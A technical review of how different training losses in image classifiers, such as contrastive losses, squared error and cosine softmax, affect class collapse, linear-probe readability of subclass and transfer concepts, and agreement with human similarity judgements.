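4. Test the probe on new images, matching clusters to the original classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

The probe classified over 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The label-only accuracy here is 50%. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

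However, the choice of pairs makes this an easy test. Airplanes and dogs look so different that a network trained to recognise the class "airplane or dog" may well learn separate features for each. A network that only has to recognise animals can rely on features that cats and dogs share.

Yang and colleagues found signs of this on CIFAR-100. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together in the t-SNE plots, although both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When they merged the classes at random instead, the subclasses were much better separated. These results come from plots, so a linear probe might still separate crabs from lobsters along a direction that the plots don't show.

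They also tried the reverse experiment, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two and training on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters. At the end, the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to other classes. The network had learned to give the two halves different labels, but the similarity of the images still affected its representations.

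The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks trained on the merged CIFAR-10 labels, but not in VGG, an older convolutional design. How much of it appeared also depended on the learning rate and weight decay. The main experiments varied the labels rather than the loss, so they didn't test whether another loss would have preserved less of this structure.

### The loss's optimum and the bias of gradient descent

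Fully minimizing the supervised contrastive loss merges the subclasses of the training images, but not necessarily those of new images. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue that gradient descent's preference for simple solutions is also needed to explain why the subclasses of new images merge, which is called class collapse.

Their theory uses a linear model and two classes, dogs and cats, which can be fluffy or not. Each example also contains random noise, and has many more dimensions than there are training examples. Xue and colleagues proved that the loss has at least two kinds of minimum:

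- **The model ignores fluffiness.** All dogs share one point whether or not they are fluffy, and no linear probe can recover the difference better than by guessing.
- **The model represents fluffiness but cancels it on the training set.** It uses the noise in each training example to offset the effect of fluffiness. All the training dogs share one point, so the loss is just as low. New examples have different noise, which doesn't cancel the effect, and a linear probe can recover fluffiness almost perfectly.

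Among the solutions that minimise the loss, the one with the smallest weights does not use fluffiness. If gradient descent tends towards small weights here, as it does in some simpler problems, it should reach that solution.

Xue and colleagues proved that the linear model can still learn fluffiness early in training if the feature's average value is far enough from zero. In their simulation, the four combinations of animal and fluffiness were clearly separate after 45 passes through the data, but the fluffy and non-fluffy examples of each class later merged.

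The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with the usual supervised contrastive loss. The accuracy of a linear probe for the 100 subclasses rose for about 200 passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses never dropped. Some subclasses reached about 80% before declining. By the end of training, average subclass accuracy was only 26.1%, not far above the 20% expected from knowing only the superclass. Comparing losses at a single checkpoint could therefore give different results depending on when training stopped.

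The theory supports the claim that the loss's optimum isn't enough to explain collapse on new images. The evidence that a preference for simplicity explains the rest is weaker, and Xue and colleagues present this idea as a conjecture. They did not prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum with the smallest weights. Lee and colleagues also object that the theory covers the spectral contrastive loss, a mathematically convenient variant that is rarely used in practice. The CIFAR-100 experiment used the standard loss and shows that the network lost the subclasses, but it does not establish why.

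A preference for simplicity can't be the whole explanation either. Chen and colleagues used the same optimiser and architecture for all their losses on CIFAR-10, and the probe's accuracy still ranged from 52% to 78%. Both the loss and how it is minimised seem to matter.

The two studies also report very different scores for what should be nearly the same measurement. After supervised contrastive training on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, the subclass probe scored 56.1% in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 26.1% in Xue and colleagues'. The networks differed in architecture, length of training and optimiser, and only Chen and colleagues added a cross-entropy output. The 30-point gap is much larger than any difference between losses in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, so subclass scores for different losses can't be compared across studies.

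### Adding a self-supervised term

The usual remedy for class collapse is to train on a weighted sum of the supervised and self-supervised contrastive losses. The self-supervised term counteracts the collapse because it pushes apart the representations of all photographs, including those in the same class. In Xue and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, giving the self-supervised term 20% of the weight raised final subclass accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%.

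Lee and colleagues worked out the optimum of such a mixture. Write $\alpha$ for the weight of the self-supervised term. If the layer has at least about as many dimensions as there are images, every optimum belongs to a family described by a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$s = 1-\delta^2\,\frac{Kn}{Kn-1}, \qquad d = -\frac{1}{K-1}+\delta^2\,\frac{K(n-1)}{(K-1)(Kn-1)}$$

At $\delta = 0$ each class has collapsed to a point, and at $\delta = 1$ all images are equally far apart, whatever their class. In between, the classes are separate but there is still some distance between the images in each class.

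A small self-supervised term doesn't always prevent collapse. Substituting these similarities into the loss shows that, with many images per class, complete collapse remains optimal as long as

$$\alpha \le \frac{Kq}{1+(K-1)q}, \qquad q = e^{-K/((K-1)\tau)}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the self-supervised term therefore needs more than about 4% of the weight with two classes, but more than 74% with 20. At a temperature of 0.1, less than 0.1% is enough in both cases. The temperature can matter as much as the choice of loss, and a comparison that tests only one mixture may misrepresent what the method can do. Real layers have far fewer dimensions than there are training images, but Lee and colleagues report that the main properties of the optimum still held in their experiments.

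Spreading out the images of a class isn't enough to make its subclasses readable. At Lee and colleagues' optimum, any two images of the same class are equally far apart, so a cat is no closer to another cat than to a dog. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own mixture. If the network is flexible enough to place any image anywhere, swapping the positions of a cat and a dog leaves the loss unchanged, so something other than the loss has to bring the cats together.

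In practice, much of this seems to come from data augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that produces the altered versions of each photograph. Altered versions of two cats may resemble each other more than either resembles a dog. Chen and colleagues tested this with a self-supervised term that pushes apart only images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, adding this term to the supervised loss raised subclass accuracy from 51.8% to 77.1%. With the term but without augmentation, accuracy was 41.7%, lower than the 51.8% reached without the term.

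This class-conditional term helped less on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, where it raised accuracy from 56.1% to 58.7%. The ordinary self-supervised term did not help there. For comparison, networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss on all fine labels reached 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 67.5% on CIFAR-100. The class-conditional term closed about two thirds of the gap on CIFAR-10 and less than a quarter on CIFAR-100.

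### Reconstruction as an alternative

Another way to preserve differences within a class is to train the network to reconstruct its input. Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, with squared error on the pixels and cross-entropy on the coarse labels. A linear probe on its compressed layer scored 62.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 54.2% for cross-entropy alone. On CIFAR-10 the two scores were almost equal, at 71.4% and 71.1%. A generic autoencoder, which is not conditioned on the class, scored 41.4% on CIFAR-10, so reconstruction alone is a poor way to make subclasses readable.

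Their best overall method combined both contrastive terms with this autoencoder and reached 79.1% on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% on CIFAR-100. But its probe receives the activations of two separately trained networks side by side. Part of the improvement may come from having a second network, so these figures don't measure the effect of a loss on one network's representations.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the combined method made hidden groups easier to find without labels. Here they used ResNet-50 networks and no additional cross-entropy output for the contrastive losses. They clustered the activations and compared the clusters with annotated groups, using the F1 score:

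| Dataset | Annotated property | Supervised contrastive | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 47.1 | 59.0 |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patch in the image | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| CelebA | Gender of blond people | 19.4 | 24.8 |

The coloured patch appears in 48% of the benign images and doesn't depend on the lesion. It was easy to find even after ordinary supervised contrastive training, although a network that reached the loss's optimum would not represent it. Clustering depends on how prominent a property is, so the low scores on CelebA don't mean a linear probe would have failed.

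### When the self-supervised term hides a concept

Self-supervised training has its own weakness, known as feature suppression. The network can often match two versions of a photograph using an easy property unrelated to its content, and training then does little to make the network learn anything harder.

Xue and colleagues added an extra channel to each MNIST image and filled it with a random number that stayed the same in every altered version of that image. A network trained with the self-supervised loss could identify an image from its number, and a digit probe reached only 61.2% accuracy. Giving half the weight to the supervised loss raised the probe's accuracy to 79.4%.

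They then added a similar channel to CIFAR-100, with a single random bit, so that both problems could occur at once:

| Training objective | Subclass accuracy | Superclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Mixture (80% supervised) | 35.7% | 63.9% |

The mixture scored best on both measures, but it beat the self-supervised loss only slightly on subclasses. Xue and colleagues don't report how much these figures varied between runs.

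The size of the layer also affects which concepts the network represents. Their theory predicts that a linear model with too few dimensions will keep only the properties that best distinguish one image from another. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths with the self-supervised loss on CIFAR-10 images with an added random channel. The accuracy of a probe for the ten classes rose from 34.4% in the narrowest network to 76.7% in one 32 times as wide. Widening every layer also makes the network more powerful, so they also tested widening only the last block, by a factor of 16. Accuracy still rose to 58.1%, which suggests that the narrow final layer caused a good part of the information loss.

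## Nine losses compared on ImageNet

The subclass tests covered a few losses, mostly on small images. Kornblith and colleagues compared nine losses on ImageNet, training eight ResNet-50 networks with each. Networks with almost the same accuracy differed greatly in what a linear probe could decode from the penultimate layer.

Five of the nine losses are softmax cross-entropy, sigmoid cross-entropy, squared error, label smoothing and cosine softmax. The other four modify cross-entropy. One penalises the final layer's weights more strongly, and the logit penalty discourages large logits. Dropout randomly sets some activations in the penultimate layer to zero during training, and logit normalisation rescales the logits to a fixed length.

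After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted linear classifiers to its penultimate activations for eight other datasets: dishes, birds, scenes, car models, pets, flowers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is fixed-feature transfer, and each classifier is a linear probe whose labels come from another dataset. The table shows four of the objectives, with Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, as the transfer test:

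| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Stanford Cars accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% |

The gap is unusually large on Cars, but the order is similar on the other datasets. Averaged over all eight datasets, the probes scored about 76% with cross-entropy, 66% with cosine softmax and 48% with squared error. Cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses, yet it was best or tied for best on every transfer dataset except Pets.

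### Class separation

Class separation measures how tightly the photographs of each class cluster. The distance between two photographs is one minus the cosine of the angle between their activations, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

compares the average distance between photographs of the same class with the average distance between photographs in general. If two zebras are typically 0.3 apart and two photographs of anything are typically 0.5 apart, $R^2$ is 0.4. Complete collapse would give 1.

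When the classes are equally large and all activations have length one, $R^2$ is also the share of the variance that the class explains, which is the prominence of the class label. Under cross-entropy, the class explains about 35% of the variance, and differences between photographs of the same class account for the other 65%. Under squared error, these differences account for only about 15%.

All eight alternatives produced higher class separation than cross-entropy. The differences appeared early and the order of the losses changed little afterwards, so they aren't explained by the length of training, which ranged from 146 passes through the data for cross-entropy to 196 for squared error. Under cross-entropy, separation on the training images peaked after 32 passes and then fell, so these networks were not simply approaching neural collapse more slowly.

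Accuracy can also improve with little change in separation. Training cross-entropy networks with AutoAugment, a stronger form of data augmentation, raised their ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%, while separation rose only from 0.349 to 0.353.

Across the nine objectives, higher separation was strongly associated with lower transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). However, nine points is a small sample, and the objectives differ in many other ways.

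### Varying the temperature within one loss

Kornblith and colleagues therefore kept the loss the same and changed one setting. They trained networks with cosine softmax at eight temperatures $\tau$. A higher temperature forces the network to bring each photograph closer to the direction of its class. Five of the eight settings show the effect:

| Temperature | ImageNet | R² | Cars | Flowers | Pets |
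|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% | 72.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 hardly changes accuracy on ImageNet but lowers accuracy on Cars by 19 points. Someone who tuned the temperature on ImageNet alone would have little reason to prefer any of these networks.

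At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax almost matches ordinary cross-entropy on all three measures in the first table (77.0%, 0.358 and 58.5%, compared with 77.0%, 0.349 and 60.3% for cross-entropy). A loss's settings can therefore matter more than which loss is used, so a claim such as "cosine softmax removes information about cars" should state the temperature.

Separation doesn't fully determine transfer. The logit penalty has a separation of 0.601 and scores 48.3% on Cars, while cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.04 has both a lower separation and a lower score.

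*Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) reports the same link between temperature and geometry for cross-entropy on normalised activations. The scale factor in this loss is the inverse of the temperature. When the scale rose from 4 to 64, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.5%, and the paper's measure of class separation fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Photographs of the same class also clustered less tightly.

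### Where in the network the losses diverge

To find out which layers the loss affects, Kornblith and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two layers through the similarities that each assigns to pairs of images:

1. Run the same $n$ images through both networks and subtract the average activations from each layer.
2. For each layer, compute the dot product of the activations for every pair of images. This gives two $n \times n$ tables, $G_X$ and $G_Y$.
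3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine between the two lists:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle G_X, G_Y\rangle}{\|G_X\|\,\|G_Y\|}$$

CKA is 1 if both layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale. It can therefore be used to compare networks whose individual activations don't correspond. When the classes are the same size, $R^2$ is a form of CKA between the activations and a table of the class labels.

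The researchers compared 18 networks, two for each loss. Corresponding layers were very similar through most of the network, whichever loss the networks were trained with. Consistent differences between losses appeared only in the last third, from around the 13th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. In these late layers, pairs of cross-entropy networks with different starting weights were much more alike than networks trained with different losses, so chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the differences between losses.

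The share of non-zero activations followed roughly the same pattern. It was broadly similar across losses in the first three of the network's four stages and depended strongly on the loss only in the last stage and the penultimate layer.

CKA can't establish that a concept probe at block 10 would work equally well under all nine losses, although this is plausible. The score depends mostly on whatever accounts for most of the variance. In the earlier example, the class moves the activations by 10 units and "striped" moves them by 0.1 in another direction. If a second network represented the class in the same way but not the stripes, and stripes were unrelated to class, CKA between the two networks would differ from 1 by less than a hundred-millionth, even though a probe could read the stripes perfectly in the first network and not at all in the second.

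### Fine-tuning almost removes the differences

The usual alternative to freezing a network is fine-tuning, which continues training all its weights on the new dataset. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained with each of the nine objectives, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each objective and dataset. The 45-point gap on Cars disappeared, with accuracy at 91.3% after cross-entropy pretraining and 91.4% after squared error. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine objectives.

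The main exception is SUN397, the scene dataset, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% and cross-entropy 63.4%.

This fits the layer comparison, since fine-tuning changes the late layers most and those are the layers where the losses differ. But the squared-error networks may not have kept the information about cars, because fine-tuning on thousands of labelled cars can teach a network features it lacked. The choice of loss matters little here for adapting a pretrained network, but the result for frozen activations is the relevant one for reading concepts from the network as it is.

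### What the transfer scores imply about concepts

Most of the probes predict object categories, not annotated attributes such as "striped" or "has wheels". Telling one car model from another probably takes many small cues, including the shape of the grille and the lights. If a probe's accuracy falls from 60% to 15%, the network may have lost a few of these cues or made all of them somewhat harder for the probe to read. Some attributes, such as a car's colour, might not be affected.

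The study's closest thing to an attribute test is in its appendix. The researchers fitted probes for five findings in the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Doctors can name these properties, and no ImageNet label depends on them. Each probe was scored by the probability that it ranks an X-ray with the finding above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. On a test set of 22,431 images, the score for fluid was 81.4% with cross-entropy, 76.7% with cosine softmax and 69.5% with squared error. Cross-entropy was significantly better than every other loss on four of the five findings and tied for best on the fifth. However, X-rays are very unlike ImageNet photographs, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the networks represent the attributes of ordinary objects.

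The transfer study also used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each image the label of the most similar training images. They compare activations by distance, without reweighting them, so their accuracy depends on prominence. Their accuracy fell under squared error. On Cars, it was 28.9% with cross-entropy and 9.1% with squared error. Linear probes can reweight the activations, but their accuracy fell too, so the information was harder to extract even with reweighting.

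The two kinds of classifier don't always rank the losses in the same order, though. On Birdsnap, a dataset of 500 bird species, label smoothing was slightly better than cross-entropy with nearest neighbours (39.2% compared with 38.4%) but worse with linear probes (53.6% compared with 55.4%). Someone who compared only distances between activations would have concluded that the label smoothing network makes bird species easier to read, the opposite of the linear probe result.

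### Why Oxford Pets is different

Oxford Pets, with 37 breeds of cat and dog, is the only dataset where several alternatives beat cross-entropy. Label smoothing scored 92.9%, sigmoid cross-entropy 92.5% and cross-entropy 92.0%, and even squared error reached 84.7%.

The likely reason is that 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. To test how well the ImageNet classes alone would do, Kornblith and colleagues matched each one to the best-fitting class of the new dataset, then used the matches to translate the cross-entropy network's ordinary predictions. This gave 71.2% on Pets but only 4.0% on Cars, where no class overlaps. A network that represented only the ImageNet class could therefore do fairly well on Pets.

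This figure serves the same purpose as label-only accuracy. Squared error scores higher on all eight datasets, for example 15.3% compared with 4.0% on Cars and about 46% compared with 7.6% on Flowers, so even these strongly clustered networks probably retain information beyond the ImageNet class. The comparison is loose, because a probe can also use how strongly a photograph resembles several ImageNet classes, which a single predicted class doesn't capture.

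Separation helps when the classes stay the same. In another experiment, the researchers discarded each network's final layer and fitted a new one for the original 1,000 classes, using only 40,000 photographs. Cross-entropy networks did worst, and networks with higher separation did substantially better. A loss that increases separation thus makes a concept easier to learn from few examples if it coincides with a training class, but harder if it cuts across the training classes.

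### Is the squared-error result an artefact?

Squared error did so much worse than the other losses that there may be a problem with the comparison. The loss's settings or the scale of its activations could be the cause.

Kornblith and colleagues used a target of $M = 60$ for the correct logit and weighted the correct class by $\kappa = 9$. They had so many combinations to try that they trained one network for each instead of three, though their final settings did better than those from earlier work. More importantly, they chose the settings for accuracy on ImageNet. The temperature experiment shows that networks with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can transfer very differently. We therefore can't treat 15.3% as a fixed property of squared error, because another target or weighting might keep more information about cars with little loss of ImageNet accuracy.

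Scale is a less convincing explanation, because the researchers tuned each probe's penalty on large weights over 45 values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{5}$, which should compensate for a uniform change of scale. Such a change also doesn't affect nearest neighbours or cosine distances, yet squared error differs from the other losses on both.

Unequal scales in different directions could still matter. If within-class differences are small compared with differences between classes, a penalised probe needs more examples to use them. Cars has only about 8,000 training images, so a probe trained on a larger set might recover more information.

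In the temperature experiment, extending the line through the two highest temperatures to squared error's separation of 0.845 gives a rough prediction of 18% on Cars and 46% on Food-101, the dataset of dishes. Squared error scored somewhat lower, at 15.3% and 39.8%, but most of its deficit is what its high separation would suggest.

The result also held in a different architecture. With Inception v3, which has no residual connections, cross-entropy gave a separation of 0.356 and 64.4% accuracy on Cars, while squared error gave 0.838 and 18.8%. The researchers reused the ResNet-50 settings, so this test doesn't address the concern about tuning. Squared error was also less accurate on ImageNet itself with Inception v3 (77.7% compared with 78.6%).

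### Placing extra layers before the classifier

If the loss mainly affects the layers closest to it, adding layers between the penultimate activations and the classifier might protect those activations. Self-supervised methods already did this by training with a small extra network, called a projector, and discarding it afterwards. In *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) tried a projector with ordinary cross-entropy.

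They split ImageNet into 652 classes for training, mostly living things, and 348 classes of man-made objects for testing. They trained a ResNet-50 on the first group for 100 passes, and a linear probe on its features then classified the second group with 55.9% accuracy. Adding a projector with two linear layers raised this to 63.1%. When they probed each of the network's five stages, accuracy peaked at the fourth without a projector but kept rising through the fifth with one. After 300 passes the gap was wider, with 54.4% accuracy without the projector and 64.1% with it.

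They also trained on all of ImageNet with two losses and fitted probes for 12 other datasets. One of these, the Describable Textures Dataset, has words for surface patterns as its classes, including "striped". It comes closer to the concepts in question than car models do:

| Training objective | Projector | Average of 12 datasets | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | 75.9% | 66.2% |
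| Cross-entropy | yes | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | no | 67.1% | 62.9% |
| Supervised contrastive | yes | 80.8% | 74.2% |

Without a projector, the supervised contrastive loss is nearly 9 points worse than cross-entropy on average. Its pull towards within-class collapse would suggest a gap in this direction. Adding a projector narrows the gap to less than a point, and on textures the contrastive loss does better than cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had credited the contrastive loss with a benefit that came from the projector.

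This is a serious problem for any comparison of losses that doesn't control for it. Contrastive methods usually include a projector and cross-entropy usually doesn't, so comparing the standard recipes changes both the loss and how far the probed layer is from it.

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, trained ResNet-50 networks with and without a projector, using cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.1. Cosine softmax was one of the losses that transferred worst in the nine-way comparison. They measured transfer to 13 datasets by the average log-odds of a correct answer, where 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy. The score was 0.25 without a projector. A projector with one hidden layer raised it to 1.15, or about 76% accuracy, while ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same (79.7% and 79.8%). A projector with three hidden layers raised the transfer score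 to 1.33 but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 77.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The best of these networks transferred better than DINO, a leading self-supervised method at the time. A network trained with cosine softmax can therefore still represent transferable information. The loss's effect on transfer depends on how far the probed layer is from the loss.

Sariyildiz and colleagues found that projectors made the penultimate activations much less sparse, and that less sparse activations transferred better. They found no strong correlation between transfer and the distance between images of the same class in the transfer datasets. Class separation on ImageNet is a different measurement, but this result is a reason not to use the tightness of clusters as a stand-in for probe accuracy.

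More recently, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared two layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The projector was much closer to neural collapse than the encoder that feeds it. Linear probes for eight other datasets had an average error of 66.4% on the projector and 41.9% on the encoder. On the original classes, the projector did better, with an error of 12.6% compared with 15.5% for the encoder. Both layers came from the same training run, with the same loss and data, so the choice of layer alone changed the average error on the other datasets by more than 24 points.

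### Later tests of the ImageNet findings

Newer studies support the main pattern and weaken part of the explanation. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature of ordinary softmax cross-entropy and fitted linear probes at every layer, which the nine-loss study didn't do. They measured how far the probes' accuracy on other datasets fell from the best layer to the last. A high temperature increased this drop from 5% to 22% in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and from 5% to 50% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The information was therefore still readable in an earlier layer.

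Their explanation is that a high temperature makes all the output probabilities nearly equal at the start of training, so the network can lower its loss only by producing larger logits. The quickest way to do this is to align successive layers along a few shared directions. The strength of these directions multiplies from layer to layer, while other directions grow more slowly. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the number of directions that contribute substantially to the logits fell from 947 to 128. Complete neural collapse would use 999, so this is a different kind of compression, in which the classes aren't equally spaced.

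The closest thing to a direct replication comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*. They propose a variant of label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing in effect penalises the gap between the correct logit and the average logit, even when the network has the answer wrong and the correct logit is already too low. MaxSup penalises the largest logit instead. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and fitted linear probes for CIFAR-10:

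| Objective | Class separation (R²) | Within-class distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.403 | 0.311 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.469 | 0.263 | 74.6% |
| Logit penalty | 0.645 | 0.284 | 72.4% |
| MaxSup | 0.519 | 0.293 | 81.0% |

The three objectives that also appear in the nine-loss study are in the same order here, both in separation and in transfer. MaxSup is an exception to the pattern that higher separation goes with worse transfer, since it has higher separation than label smoothing but transfers almost as well as cross-entropy. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its larger within-class distances. But within-class distance doesn't correctly rank all four objectives by transfer either. The logit penalty has larger within-class distances than label smoothing and transfers worse, so neither measure can replace a probe for the concept of interest.

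Label smoothing lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.8 points in this study and by 0.8 points in Kornblith and colleagues' study, where the cross-entropy probe reached 92.4%. The probing procedures evidently weren't equivalent, so only the direction of the effect generalizes across the two studies.

*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) comes closer to testing a concept directly. Networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 objects, with MNIST digits as an irrelevant distraction. Label smoothing significantly reduced the information about the digits in the internal representations, without significantly improving accuracy on the objects. A digit's identity is much like "striped" in a network trained to name animals, because a person can name it and the training label doesn't depend on it.

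There is less evidence for vision transformers. In Wang and colleagues' test on unseen classes, a projector improved a small Swin transformer by only 1.7 points (58.9% to 60.6%), compared with 7.2 points for ResNet-50. They suggest that the transformer's activations already mixed seen and unseen classes well. If so, the layer next to the loss may lose less information in a transformer, but this result comes from one architecture trained with one loss. Zhou and colleagues pretrained another transformer, DeiT-Small, with three objectives and then fine-tuned it to label the regions of an image. It scored 42.1% with cross-entropy, 42.4% with label smoothing and 42.8% with MaxSup. These small differences are consistent with the earlier fine-tuning result and provide little evidence about frozen activations.

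These follow-up experiments all used ImageNet or smaller datasets. Kornblith and colleagues expected that larger datasets with more finely divided classes might reduce the conflict between accuracy and transfer. They cite two studies of networks pretrained on very large datasets, in which a stronger penalty on the final layer's weights helped linear transfer to some new tasks but not others. In their own comparison, the same penalty reduced accuracy on Cars from 60.3% to 50.3%. They suggest that the larger datasets may have contained many of the classes in the new tasks, just as ImageNet contains many of the classes in Pets, but they did not test this.

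## Human concept dimensions in ImageNet and image-text models

The probes in the nine-loss comparison mostly predicted object categories from other datasets, which are only a proxy for the properties people notice in objects. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested ResNet-50 networks from that comparison against 1.46 million human similarity judgements. How well the raw activations matched these judgements varied a lot with the training loss, but much less after a linear transformation reweighted the activations.

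### The odd-one-out task

The judgements are about images from THINGS, a collection that covers 1,854 kinds of object, all with concrete names such as "candelabra". In an earlier study, Hebart and colleagues showed 5,301 people three images at a time, each of a different kind of object, and asked which was least like the other two.

The odd one out is obvious among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 50% of people choose the table, 30% the knife and 20% the candelabra, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most half of the responses. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that the highest achievable accuracy is 67.22%, give or take about one percentage point, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

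Muttenthaler and colleagues used a statistical model called VICE to find out which properties explain the choices. VICE gives each object a list of scores, many of them close to zero, and adjusts the scores until they predict which two objects people will see as most alike. The fitted model has 45 dimensions and agrees with about 64% of the human answers, not far below the ceiling. People can easily interpret the dimensions, which include animals, food, vehicles, sports-related objects and royal objects. VICE derives these concepts from the human answers, whereas a researcher collecting photographs for a "striped" probe chooses the concept in advance.

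### Similarity before and after a linear transformation

The simplest way to get a network's odd-one-out choice is to compute the cosine similarity between its activations for each pair of the three images. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. The choice depends on how strongly the network represents each concept. Suppose a network uses one activation for "animal" and another for "striped", and represents a zebra as (3, 1), a horse as (3, 0) and a striped shirt as (0, 1). The zebra has a similarity of 0.95 to the horse and 0.32 to the shirt, so the shirt is the odd one out. If "animal" had a value of 1 and "striped" a value of 3, the horse would be the odd one out, although the network would represent the same two properties.

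The second measurement allows for such differences in weighting. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a square matrix $T$ that transforms the activations before the comparison. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ becomes $S_{ij} = (Tx_i)\cdot(Tx_j)$, and the probability that they form the pair in a triplet with image $k$ is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

They chose $T$ to make the human answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. They split the objects into separate groups for fitting and testing, so a good score can't come from memorising particular objects. In the zebra example, multiplying the second activation by 9 would be enough to change the answer.

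The transformed score reflects availability better than the raw score does, but it isn't the accuracy of a concept probe. The same matrix has to work for all the concepts, and a concept that rarely affects people's choices has little effect on the score.

### Results for each loss

The table gives the share of human answers that each ResNet-50 matched, using figures from the paper's appendix. The softmax row is for a network from an earlier set. That network has almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.9%) as the softmax network in the nine-loss study.

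| Objective | Raw activations | After transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax | 52.8% | 54.8% |
| Stronger penalty on final-layer weights | 52.6% | 53.7% |
| Dropout | 51.3% | 53.4% |
| Logit normalisation | 51.1% | 54.9% |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Logit penalty | 47.7% | 53.7% |
| Label smoothing | 45.8% | 54.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 44.7% | 53.4% |
| Squared error | 41.0% | 48.7% |

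The raw scores span almost 12 points, although the networks all classify between 76.9% and 78.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After the transformation, the scores span about 6 points, mostly because of squared error, and the other eight objectives are within 1.5 points of one another. Label smoothing scores 5 points below softmax cross-entropy on the raw activations but slightly above it after the transformation, so its low raw score is due more to how the network weights the concepts than to which ones it represents.

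Architecture made very little difference. The appendix lists 16 convolutional networks, from the small MobileNet to the large NASNet, that earlier researchers trained with softmax cross-entropy and similar settings. Their ImageNet accuracy ranges from 71.7% to 80.8%, but they all match between 50.4% and 51.7% of human answers before the transformation and between 52.6% and 53.8% after it. This spread is a rough guide to which differences between losses deserve attention. The advantage of cosine softmax and logit normalisation after the transformation is only about as large as the spread, whereas the deficit of squared error is about four times as large.

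Networks with other designs score lower. EfficientNets match 41% to 46% of answers before the transformation, and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet with softmax match about 42%. These networks come from other research groups, which used different training settings, so their lower scores don't establish that architecture matters. Still, the evidence against an effect of architecture comes from convolutional networks.

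Across all the networks in the study, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people on THINGS was 0.10 before the transformation and 0.22 after it. Muttenthaler and colleagues also built an odd-one-out task from the superclasses of CIFAR-100, where two images share a superclass and the third doesn't. Accuracy on that task rose strongly with ImageNet accuracy, so the weak correlation on THINGS is due to the human judgements rather than the odd-one-out format.

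#### A different order from the transfer results

Cosine softmax has the highest raw score here, but it was among the worst losses for transfer. The two tests depend on different information. A THINGS triplet always shows three different kinds of object, so it tests whether a network places trucks closer to buses than to spoons, but not whether it can tell two models of car apart. A loss can pull the photographs of each class tightly together and still arrange the classes in a way that people would recognise.

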